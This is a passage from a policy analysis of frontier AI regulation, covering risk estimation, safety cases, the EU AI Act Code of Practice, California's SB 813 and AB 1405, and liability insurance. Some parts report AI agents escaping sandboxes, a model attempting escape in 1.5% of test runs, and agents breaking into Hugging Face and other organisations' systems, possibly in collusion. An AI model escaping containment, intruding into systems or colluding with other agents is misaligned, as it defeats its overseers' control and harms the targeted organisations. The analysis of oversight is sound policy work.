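Anthropic published a better-defined number. Its model Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape a sandbox in 1.5% of runs in a test where it could not complete the task any other way. In a PRA, this would be the probability of a failure after an initiating event, and an analyst would still need to know how often such tasks come up in practice. A million tasks would produce about 15 escape attempts if one in 1,000 were of this kind, and about 1,500 if one in ten were.

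Near misses are much more useful for disproving a safety claim than for estimating how often failures occur. A developer that had argued that its sandbox would contain its agents would have had to abandon that argument after the July incident, however rare such escapes were. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that the incident showed why it should not rely on sandboxing alone.

Near misses could reveal a trend only if developers agreed on what counts as an incident and reported how many runs they had searched. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that OpenAI began a new internal reporting process in September, when it disclosed six more incidents. The process may improve OpenAI's own records, but it won't make them comparable with other developers' records. Even good records would be of little help in estimating the risk of disasters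 if, as with offshore oil, disasters have different causes from common accidents.

### Making the developer prove its case

If the risk can't be measured well, it matters who bears the burden of proof. Under affirmative safety, a developer must show that the risk is below a limit before it may proceed, so uncertainty counts against the developer. Wisakanto and colleagues say that existing frontier safety frameworks instead treat further scaling as the default. The usual way to meet such a burden is a safety case, as in the British offshore industry. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed safety cases as one way for developers to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy.

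Under the definition in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), a safety case covers a system "in a given context". Specifying the context helps engineers be precise, but it also lets a developer choose one narrower than the model's actual use. For example, a developer could show that a model is safe when used through its website and leave out what happens if a thief copies it.

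Without an agreed limit, a law based on affirmative safety would have to begin with a general principle and leave specific rules for later, as Schuett and colleagues recommend. Developers would first have to argue in writing that the risk was acceptable. The regulator could later require particular tests and, if the methods proved reliable, set numerical limits. In the early years, however, reviewers would decide what counted as acceptable, so much would depend on their competence and independence.

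OpenAI endorsed a version of this idea on 28 September 2026 in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, writing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. The company called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be hard.

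The following procedures are fairly demanding, but none requires anyone to calculate a probability. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, someone other than the case's author must write a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the argument. Each senior reviewer, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, training pauses automatically.

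But the guidelines only cover reinforcement learning, not the use of the finished model. In November, OpenAI described further safety reviews before a model moves from research to use by employees, and again before public release. The people with a veto work for OpenAI. The company resumed training on 1 October, three days after publishing the guidelines, whereas a British offshore installation would have had to wait for HSE. On 22 October, METR and Redwood reported that they had not verified OpenAI's fixes for the flaws they had found in an earlier review.

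The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thinks full implementation would leave the industry "miles ahead" of where it is. He doubts it would amount to a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI, partly because he distrusts attempts to list every risk, which raise the NRC's completeness problem again.

### False assurance or useful guesses

Westover (2026) objects more strongly, arguing in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Reviewers would therefore have to rely on unprincipled judgements, while companies would be under great pressure to continue. He expects dangerous development to go on "with a stamp of approval". He would rather restrict the use of AI in AI research now, for example by limiting the computing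 power companies use for it, and develop a science of risk assessment in the meantime.

The Davis-Besse case supports his worry, since the NRC justified postponing a shutdown there partly with a risk estimate that looked acceptable. AI risk estimates are far less reliable than the NRC's, and developers have more to gain from a favourable one.

However, a risk still has to be judged even if nobody estimates it. Westover wants governments to decide the pace of AI progress holistically, based partly on risk assessments, and his claim that full speed is unsafe is itself a judgement about risk. Writing down the steps behind a judgement lets critics challenge the weak ones. In the phishing example, a critic might accept every figure except the chance that safeguards fail, and ask the developer for evidence about that. WASH-1400 was useful in the same way, even though its estimate of the total risk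 was overconfident.

A regulator can safely use a rough risk estimate as a reason to investigate something or require another precaution, but should not yet use one to let a developer drop a precaution. A false alarm that leads to an unnecessary test wastes the developer's time and money, whereas wrongly dismissing a danger could harm the public. Regulators could relax this rule once they had compared enough predictions with what happened afterwards.

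### What could work now

A regulator could already require AI developers to maintain a list of hazards, rank them roughly and explain the ranking, and could use that ranking to direct its inspectors. It could collect incident reports in a common format. It could also require developers to write a safety case, let an outsider challenge it, and pause when an event disproves one of its main claims. It could not yet license models by their calculated risk, or relax a developer's duties based on a calculation, as the NRC does for nuclear plants under Regulatory Guide 1.174. A regulator therefore mostly can't offer AI developers the relaxed duties that attracted nuclear plants to voluntary risk-informed rules.

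Methods for estimating risk are immature, so it might be better to try them voluntarily first. A legislature that required one now could make developers spend years producing useless numbers. Westover also thinks it would be hard to write good legislation about what a safety case should contain. These difficulties are a good argument against requiring a particular calculation, such as the one in the workbook that Wisakanto and colleagues designed. Developers could try several methods voluntarily and compare the results.

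The difficulty of estimating these risks is a poor argument for making the underlying records voluntary, because developers hold most of the missing data and can suffer for sharing it honestly. After the reports of tens of thousands of incidents, Florida's attorney general asked a court to halt ChatGPT's development. A company that had searched its logs less thoroughly would have had less to report. OpenAI has also complained that pausing training put it at a competitive disadvantage when it didn't know whether other developers apply comparable standards. Requiring every frontier developer to keep logs, report incidents and submit a written safety case would reduce both problems, provided the regulator could check the reports. The safety cases would probably be uneven at first, but the nuclear risk assessments that followed the NRC's 1988 request were also uneven and still revealed hundreds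 of possible safety improvements.

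## The European Union's voluntary code for meeting compulsory AI duties

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm. One way to show that they are doing so is to follow the Code of Practice, published in 2025. Signing the code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign still has the same legal duty and must show in some other way that it is meeting it. By contrast, a chemical company that stayed out of Responsible Care, its industry's voluntary program, had no duties beyond the ordinary law.

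### The duty and the code

A general-purpose model is one that people can use for many tasks, such as the models behind chatbots. The European Commission lists four special duties for developers of the most capable of these, which the Act calls models with systemic risk. These developers must notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, report incidents, and protect the model against cyberattacks. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the risks include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

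These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. In July 2026 the EU postponed its separate rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 or later. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) confirms that the duties on general-purpose models already apply.

The Act gives little detail on how to carry out a risk assessment. Independent experts therefore drafted the code, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all developers of general-purpose models, while the chapter on safety and security is only for those whose models pose systemic risk.

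### What the safety chapter requires

The chapter by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* starts with the developer's frontier safety framework. The framework must explain which safeguards the developer will add as its models become more capable, how it divides responsibility for the risks, and when it expects to have a model more dangerous than any it has built. The developer must review the framework at least yearly, and sooner if a serious incident or near miss suggests that the risks are no longer acceptable. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models, gets an unredacted copy within five business days.

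For each risk, the developer tests the model, works out how it could cause harm, and estimates the probability and severity of that harm. The estimate may be a number or a label such as "moderate" or "critical". Allowing labels is sensible because nobody can yet calculate these risks precisely.

The developer then compares the results with risk tiers it has defined itself. The tiers must be measurable and based on the model's capabilities, and at least one must be higher than the model has reached. The developer must also include a safety margin, because its tests may have missed something or users may get around the safeguards. It may go ahead only if it judges the risk acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards, hold back or withdraw the model if necessary, and assess the risk again.

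Suppose a hypothetical developer's next cyberattack tier begins when a model completes 50% of a set of simulated break-ins. Its new model completes 42%. Better prompting has raised such scores by up to 10 percentage points after release, so the developer adds 10 points as a margin. The adjusted score of 52% puts the model in the next tier, and the developer must add the safeguards it promised for that tier, such as limiting access to vetted users. If it had set the boundary at 60%, the model would have needed no extra safeguards.

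Before release, the developer sends the AI Office a model report that, like a safety case, explains in detail why the risks are acceptable. The report must describe the conditions under which the argument would no longer hold, so a developer that relied on a sandbox to contain its model should have to revisit its argument after an escape. It must also include the results of all relevant tests, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each test, which makes it harder to show only flattering examples. But unlike a British offshore operator, the developer doesn't have to wait for the regulator to accept its argument.

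The chapter also requires the model report to include any reports from outside evaluators and explain whether their findings influenced the decision to proceed. After release, the developer must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model and to the version with the fewest safeguards. It may not retaliate against them for what they publish, and it can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. These access rules don't apply if the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, one that already meets the chapter's criteria.

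Signatories must also report serious incidents. Before any incident happens, they must keep records that would help explain one, because this information is often scattered or overwritten by the time anyone looks for it. Reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. This should help honest developers, who can suffer for disclosing more than their rivals, although it doesn't protect them from bad publicity or from courts outside Europe.

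Most of the chapter, including the framework and the model report, is management-based regulation. The rule that developers may proceed only when risk is acceptable is performance-based in form, but each developer chooses its own target. The security section is closer to ordinary performance-based regulation. A developer names the attackers it intends to keep out and can replace most of the listed precautions with others that achieve the same objectives. A few details, such as the five samples and the 30-day limit, are prescriptive. The whole process is also risk-informed, but the regulator does not set limits as the NRC does.

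### Who signed

Kroet (2025) reported that about 26 companies were among the first to sign the code. By September 2026, the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter.

According to Outlook Business, xAI considered the transparency and copyright rules harmful. It has to show by other means that it meets the Act's requirements on those subjects. This resembles the cherry-picking that worried the NRC, except that xAI has the same legal duties whichever chapters it signs.

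Meta refused to sign any of the code, claiming that it restricts innovation and that Europe was heading in the wrong direction. The major Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed either, according to the encyclopaedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

Public criticism of the code did not reliably predict which companies would refuse to sign it. The Decoder's *No grace period, no pause* (2025) reported that Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, had both called it unworkable. More than 45 companies, including Mistral AI and Black Forest Labs, also asked the Commission to postpone the Act by two years and argued that the code went beyond the law. Google, Mistral and Black Forest Labs still signed it. They may have decided that the code was tolerable, or that following it was easier than finding another way to comply.

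### What a signature is worth

The European Commission will focus its enforcement for signatories on whether they follow the code, according to its *General FAQ*. It expects this to give them less paperwork and more legal certainty. It also promised to treat signatories as acting in good faith if they couldn't carry out every commitment immediately. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could also expect smaller fines.

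A developer that doesn't follow the code has to report its own safety measures to the AI Office and explain how they satisfy the law. The Commission suggests a gap analysis, which compares the developer's measures with those in the code. It also warns that such developers may receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about how they comply.

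Published accounts disagree about how much legal protection the code provides. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal article, states that following the code gives a developer a presumption of conformity, which means the Commission would have to assume that the developer complied with the law unless it could show otherwise.

Following the code doesn't create a legal presumption that a developer complies with the Act. Under *Article 55*, developers may rely on a code to demonstrate compliance until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, which is a European technical standard adopted at the Commission's request. Only compliance with a harmonised standard creates the presumption, and only for the duties that the standard covers. Under the code's own terms, adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance, and *European Union publishes its general purpose AI code of practice* (2025), from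 the law-firm blog Technology's Legal Edge, also concludes that the code gives no legal presumption. The Commission could therefore accept that a developer had followed the code and still find that the developer had broken the law.

### What the Commission can do

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and, if they are insufficient, evaluate the model. It can also restrict a model's access to the European market, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). In September a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, Cornelißen, 2026).

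Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The €15 million ceiling applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million.

Losing the European market could cost a large developer more than a fine. In that respect, the Commission's power to recall a model resembles the NRC's power to close a plant or the FAA's to hold back aircraft. But the NRC and FAA license the activity in advance, while an AI developer can release a model without the Commission's approval, so the Commission has to act afterwards. A recall also protects European customers but doesn't necessarily stop the developer from running the model internally. The best-known incidents of 2026 happened during internal tests, so the Commission's power to demand better safeguards may matter more for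 such accidents.

All of this depends on having enough experts. The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff in the week before enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The Commission is building its own secure test environments so it doesn't have to rely only on what developers report, according to *EU-Kommission* (etailment, 2026).

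### The first investigations

OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their agents' attacks on outside organisations before telling the public, Commission officials said in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic's models had entered the systems of three organisations after a testing partner mistakenly left the models connected to the internet.

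The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August. One set of requests concerned safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Companies can be fined for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

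The Commission did not name the recipients at first. On 9 October dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, had named OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies. The AI Office had judged the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed voluntarily to be insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

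In November the Commission asked both companies for more information about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The Commission had received replies by 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*.

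On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI that month or in January. A spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. The Commission had not yet fined either company.

The case may depend on whether the Act covers internal testing, which lawyers dispute, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The Act exempts some pre-market research, but it also requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess the risks of developing them. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

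The code is clearer, because signatories agree to manage risk throughout a model's life, including before release. However, developers use the code to show that they meet the Act's duties. If a court decided that those duties did not cover the tests, that part of the code would be little more than a voluntary promise.

### Does it matter who refuses?

Self-selection is less harmful here than in the chemical industry, because developers that refuse the code must still control their risks and may face more questions from the regulator. The code also influences these developers, since the Commission uses it as the baseline for a gap analysis. Mätzler writes that the AI Office expects developers to sign the code or comply with its three chapters in another way.

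This works only if the Commission examines the developers that refuse. Checking a developer's own system takes more work than checking adherence to a familiar code, and the evaluation unit is small, so examining these developers would leave fewer people to check the signatories. If Meta submitted a long gap analysis and nobody had time to test its claims, Meta would lose little by refusing.

Nobody has shown that signatories are safer than other developers. Comparing the two groups' known incidents would be misleading. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed the code and reported serious incidents, but they also run some of the most capable agents and may have reported incidents more carefully than others, as members of Responsible Care may have done.

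### Too loose or too burdensome

The code may be too loose, mainly because it lets developers choose how much risk to accept. The research centre CSET points out that developers must set their risk tiers in advance, which makes it harder to relax a limit when a profitable model is ready for release. A developer can still revise its framework, but it must record and explain the change, and the AI Office will see it. These requirements help to discourage sudden changes, but they do not correct a limit that was too generous from the start.

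In an open letter that Uuk describes, three civil society groups and supporters including the computer scientist Stuart Russell argue that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. They say the EU needs the capacity to verify these, for example by checking test results and how much computing power a developer used. They also call on the Commission to go beyond information requests and use evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. Boeing's experience with its safety management system makes the request for verification seem reasonable.

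The code covers some relevant dangers. *Regulating AI Agents* notes that developers must consider whether a model might collude with other AI systems, and several hundred agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. But OpenAI had signed the code almost a year before the attack, so listing the danger was not enough to prevent it.

The law firm Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* raises the opposite complaint, that the code's extensive obligations may conflict with how companies already organise compliance and audits. This burden is real, but the safety chapter applies to only a few developers, and smaller ones may submit less detailed reports. A large developer with a better system can also decline to sign the code and defend its own system. But if officials treat every departure from the code as a gap to explain, a developer may sign to avoid the argument even when its own method is safer.

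The US government has also criticised the code, and Bloomberg reports that President Trump accuses the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies. The Commission may therefore hesitate to recall an American model even when it has evidence to justify a recall.

The AI Office must review the code at least every two years, but signatories can decline a new version, and they can withdraw from the current one at any time. If the EU makes the code much stricter, some may leave. They would still have their duties under the Act, but the Commission would have to assess more developers' systems one by one.

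## California's opt-in verification of AI developers

In September 2026 California passed a law to set up expert inspectors for AI developers, but no developer has to use them. The bill originally resembled a 2025 proposal by Dean Ball, who had also argued for regulating companies instead of models. Private organisations would certify developers that volunteered, and in exchange those developers would gain protection from some lawsuits. Legislators had removed almost all of that protection by the time the governor signed the bill.

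### Ball's bargain

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) calls for a public commission to license private organisations that set safety and security standards for AI developers. A federal commission might include the heads of the government's standards institute and the White House science office, and members chosen by Congress and the president. It would assess applicants' technical ability and independence from the industry, but would have no general power to write rules.

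A developer could then choose a licensed organisation to audit it once a year against published standards. These might cover how well a model resists attempts to bypass its safeguards, or how the developer monitors for dangerous requests. Ball wants several organisations to compete so that they try different methods and keep costs down.

In return, the developer would receive a safe harbour, meaning legal protection for a firm that meets a stated standard. If a fraudster used a certified model to empty a pensioner's bank account, the pensioner could sue the fraudster but not the developer, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The protection would cover only misuse by others, so OpenAI would still have been liable for any damage from its agents' attack on Hugging Face, which happened during the company's own testing.

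Ball defends this protection by comparing AI to the telephone network and the electricity supply. Victims of telephone fraud can't sue the telephone company, and a company could hardly operate if it had to pay for every misuse of such a general technology. The comparison is imperfect, because a developer can train its model to refuse a fraudster's request, while a telephone company has no equivalent way to make its network refuse. Ball also worries that judges and juries with no expertise would write the first AI safety standards, based on whichever cases happened to reach them.

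A developer that broke the standards could lose its certificate. The commission could also revoke a negligent certifier's licence, and all of that certifier's clients would then lose their protection. Ball expects this risk to stop developers from flocking to the laxest certifier, because a careful developer would avoid sharing a certifier with a careless rival.

The threat of revocation has to be credible. Suppose a lax certifier saves a developer $10 million a year, and losing protection would cost it $200 million. The developer should avoid that certifier only if it thinks the chance of revocation is above 5% a year. A commission might hesitate to punish several developers for one certifier's failure, and Ball himself calls revocation a "blunt instrument" for serious misconduct. The threat would also be weaker if developers could quickly get certified elsewhere.

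### How SB 813 lost its reward

SB 813 started in February 2025 as a bill about how long occupational therapists must keep patient records, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). In March its author, state senator Jerry McNerney, replaced the text with a plan for certifying AI. Fathom, an organisation where Ball was a fellow, sponsored the bill.

| Version | Who would choose the private verifiers | What verification would do for a developer in court |
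|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | The state attorney general | Provide a defence against claims for injury or property damage |
| May 2025 | The state attorney general | Create a presumption that the developer took reasonable care |
| January 2026 | A new state commission | Nothing |
| July 2026 | A state agency, using a new commission's criteria | Count as relevant evidence |
| Signed law, September 2026 | The Government Operations Agency | Count as relevant evidence |

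In the pensioner's case, the first version would have let the developer defeat the claim by showing that its model was certified at the time. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) described this as civil immunity, and the law firm Pillsbury called it a "certification shield". The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) analysed the second version, under which the pensioner could still have won, but only with evidence that the developer had been careless despite the certificate. Emails showing that staff had ignored warnings about the same fraud might have been enough.

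The appropriations committee held the bill back in May 2025. When it returned in January 2026, it no longer offered developers a benefit in court, and both sides opposed it. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists the California Chamber of Commerce and the Consumer Attorneys of California among the opponents. TechNet, a trade group for technology companies, complained that the bill "lacks clear incentives". This was a fair point, since the bill now offered developers little in return for submitting to inspection.

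By the summer, the bill set two levels of standards. Ordinary auditors would check whether an AI system met the minimum that state law required, and independent verification organizations (IVOs) would check whether it went substantially further. The Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven commissioners could know enough to oversee standards for every use of AI, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). In July, the committee amended the bill to add the clause about evidence.

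In August legislators dropped the commission and the two levels. The Assembly then passed the bill by 67 votes to 6 and the Senate passed it without opposition, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026). The final bill required little of developers, which probably contributed to the lopsided votes.

### What the signed law requires

The signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), places nearly all its duties on the Government Operations Agency. By 1 January 2028, the agency must decide what an auditor has to show to become an IVO and write procedures for suspending or removing one. It must consider each applicant's expertise, risk assessment methods, and independence from the companies the applicant assesses. It must also convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, and report their findings to the legislature.

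An IVO must send the agency and the legislature an annual report on its standards, methods and funding, starting no sooner than a year after its designation. If the agency uses all the time it is allowed, the first reports will arrive in 2029 at the earliest. Developers may pay IVOs at market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result of the verification.

The law imposes no duties on developers and explicitly does not require anyone to hire an IVO or undergo an audit to develop or use an AI system in California. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office describes the framework as voluntary in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

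All that remains of the legal reward is a clause on evidence. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit's compliance with a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. This helps developers little, because a court might well have considered a careful independent audit anyway. Failing to meet a standard also doesn't by itself make a developer liable.

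The companion law, AB 1405, is stricter, but its requirements apply to auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state must open a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may sell or conduct a covered audit without registering. A covered audit examines the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law, so it could check whether a frontier developer follows the safety framework that California already requires it to publish.

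Registered auditors may not review their own earlier work or have a financial interest in the company they audit. Their reports must describe any deficiencies and anything they could not examine, and they must keep the supporting records for at least ten years. The state can remove an auditor that breaks the rules and refer it to the attorney general. An earlier version of the bill would have barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The signed version only stops an individual from seeking or accepting such a job during the audit, so an auditor hoping to work for a developer still has a reason to please it.

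California has therefore made registration compulsory for the auditors while leaving most audits optional for developers. Regulating the auditors first makes some sense. The Assembly committee identified several recent California bills that had at some stage required AI audits, and none had become law with the requirement intact. Trade groups had objected that the AI auditing industry was "virtually non-existent" and lacked professional standards. The two laws begin to address that objection. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that she saw them as a first step towards "more required or expected audits". OpenAI said it would prefer a federal requirement for independent assessments but supported California's laws as progress. Illinois has already made audits compulsory, and a draft federal bill from June 2026 would require large frontier developers to hire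 a licensed IVO.

### An earlier trial with medical software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether many medical devices can be sold, tried a similar bargain in its Pre-Cert pilot between 2017 and 2022. The FDA normally reviews individual products, which is awkward for software that developers update constantly. In the pilot, it planned to appraise the developer first. A company that did well could expect a faster review, or no review for some lower-risk products, and would share data on how its products performed in real use.

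The appraisal covered patient safety, product quality, clinical responsibility, cybersecurity and a proactive culture. More than 100 companies asked to take part, and in September 2017 the FDA chose nine, including Apple, Samsung, Roche and the non-profit Tidepool. The agency wanted companies that varied in size and type of product but had a good record of developing software. It could therefore learn little from the pilot about how to handle careless companies.

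The FDA concluded in its final report, *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), that the approach would need new legislation. The law required the agency to review devices, even if it had a favourable opinion of their maker. It had to run the pilot through an existing route for novel devices of low or moderate risk, and it found few suitable products. When the FDA accepts a device by this route, it creates a category that competitors can also use, so it couldn't reserve the easier treatment for companies it had appraised.

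Companies volunteered when the reward was quicker access to a market that the FDA controlled. But nine selected companies and a handful of products could not show whether a good appraisal predicted safer software. Boeing's experience is a reason to doubt that it would, since the FAA accepted the company's safety management system when many employees didn't understand it.

California's legislature had the legal power to offer the reward Ball proposed but decided against it, unlike the FDA, which wanted to offer a reward but lacked the power.

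### Who would join, and what victims would lose

A safe harbour is worth only as much to a developer as the lawsuits it prevents would have cost, which limits what it can achieve. Suppose people who misuse a developer's model cause $100 million of harm a year. The developer can spend $5 million a year on basic precautions, which cut the harm to $80 million, or $30 million on thorough ones, which cut it to $40 million. A strict certifier demands the thorough precautions, and a certified developer pays no damages. The table shows what happens with these invented numbers if courts would otherwise make the developer pay for all, half or a fifth of the harm.

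| Share of harm the developer pays for | Precautions without certification | Harm without certification | Does it seek certification? | Resulting harm | Victims' uncompensated losses, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Thorough | $40m | Yes | $40m | $0, then $40m |
| Half | Basic | $80m | Yes | $40m | $40m, then $40m |
| A fifth | None | $100m | No | $100m | $80m, then $80m |

If courts work perfectly, the developer already takes thorough precautions, so accepting the safe harbour makes nobody safer and victims lose all their compensation. If courts rarely make the developer pay, it expects to lose only $20 million a year in lawsuits and won't spend $30 million to avoid them. The bargain works well in the middle case, where the developer saves $15 million, harm falls by half and victims are no worse off overall.

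A lax certifier that demanded only basic precautions would attract the developer in all three cases. Where courts work perfectly, this would raise the harm from $40 million to $80 million, and victims would bear all of it. The certifier's strictness is therefore very important, because the safe harbour removes the threat of lawsuits that would otherwise encourage the developer to be careful.

Nobody knows which row is closest to reality for frontier AI. Victims may struggle to prove that a particular model helped a fraudster, and most lawsuits end in dismissal or settlement. However, a law from the California Legislature (2025) stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Laws like this make lawsuits more threatening, which would make a safe harbour more attractive if the state offered one.

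Ball accepts that legislators could weaken the protection, for example by limiting it to incidents with less than $500 million of property damage or by making it a presumption of reasonable care that victims could rebut. Either change would let victims keep more of their rights, but he expects that a presumption could lead some developers not to opt in.

He also points out that lawsuits compensate victims inefficiently. Only about half of the money awarded reaches them, compared with an estimated 85% under the federal programme for people injured by vaccines. But that programme gives injured people another way to get paid, whereas Ball's safe harbour would take away the pensioner's claim against the developer without creating a compensation fund to replace it. Adding a fund paid for by certified developers would make the scheme fairer to victims but less attractive to developers.

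California's signed law avoids this problem because victims keep their right to sue, but it gives developers much less reason to join. Some will probably hire an IVO to reassure business customers, and Ball thinks a respected certificate could matter more to developers than an ordinary government fine. A developer that expects a bad audit has a reason to refuse, because the report would list its weaknesses and might later help someone sue it. The careful developers may therefore be the ones that join, the reverse of what happened with Responsible Care. In the example of five firms with different costs of joining, most of the harm would then remain.

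### Whether compulsory insurance would do better

Insurance would keep the threat of lawsuits and give insurers a reason to supervise the developer. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when this reduces harm. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, though he says it did not fund the research. Insurance can make a firm less careful because the insurer will pay for its accidents. An insurer can counteract this by charging careless firms more, inspecting them, leaving them to pay part of each loss, or refusing to cover them. Insurers have sometimes enforced safety codes and paid for safety research, but they have also underpriced risks to win customers and encouraged superficial compliance.

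Insurance is most useful when an accident could cost more than the firm owns. Suppose a developer with $2 billion of assets has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $20 billion of damage, and a precaution costing $5 million a year would halve that chance. The precaution would save the owners an average of only $1 million a year, because they can't lose more than $2 billion. An insurer that covered the full $20 billion would save an average of $10 million a year, so it could offer a discount large enough to pay for the precaution. But an insurer that covered only $500 million, the most that private nuclear insurers offer per policy, would save just $250,000 a year. Requiring developers to buy only a small amount of cover would therefore do little to prevent catastrophes.

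Developers could also buy insurance voluntarily, but those who most need it might not. Economists traditionally worried that the riskiest customers would buy the most cover. Finkelstein and McGarry, in *Multiple Dimensions of Private Information* (2006), found that the opposite can also happen. Older Americans who took more care of their health were more likely to buy insurance for nursing-home care and less likely to need it. AI companies may behave differently, but Trout thinks their founders are prone to optimism and overconfidence. An overconfident founder would see little point in buying insurance, and officials who compared insured developers with uninsured ones would give the insurers too much credit for any difference in safety.

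Trout therefore favours an insurance mandate that would cover a few major developers and focus on catastrophes. Ideally, the developers would buy cover from a specialised insurer that they owned jointly, and none could satisfy the mandate with an insurer it owned alone. NEIL, the nuclear companies' collective insurer, is a discouraging precedent because it doesn't seem to have helped at Peach Bottom. An AI insurer would also have to set prices using far worse risk estimates than nuclear insurers have. But it would lose its own money if it was too lenient, whereas an IVO earns its fee whether or not the developer later causes an accident.

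Compulsory insurance would partly conflict with Ball's safe harbour, because developers have no liability for misuse to insure if victims can't sue them over it. But Ball would leave developers liable for accidents with their own models, such as an escape during testing. Trout's analysis suggests that insurance is particularly useful for catastrophic accidents that harm people other than a firm's customers, so a legislature could require cover for these accidents even if it protected certified developers from lawsuits over misuse.

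## Company promises, the White House accord and state mandates in the United States

SB 813 lets AI developers refuse inspection, but the leading American developers face two other kinds of oversight. In September 2026, several of them signed a voluntary accord with President Trump that promises internal controls and outside audits. Three states have also passed laws requiring similar practices. The accord and the laws cover many of the same companies, and they differ mainly in the consequences for a company that stops following these practices.

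### Promises from 2023 to 2026

In July 2023, seven AI developers promised the Biden White House that they would test new models for dangerous abilities before release and protect unreleased models from theft, among other things. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below a level they had set in advance.

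The companies kept these promises unevenly. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on what they had disclosed about them. OpenAI scored 83%, but the average was about 50%, and the average for protecting models from theft was 17%. A company that guarded its models well but said nothing about it would also score badly, so these figures partly measure openness. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), California's legislators also found that the major developers had made safety frameworks an industry practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public.

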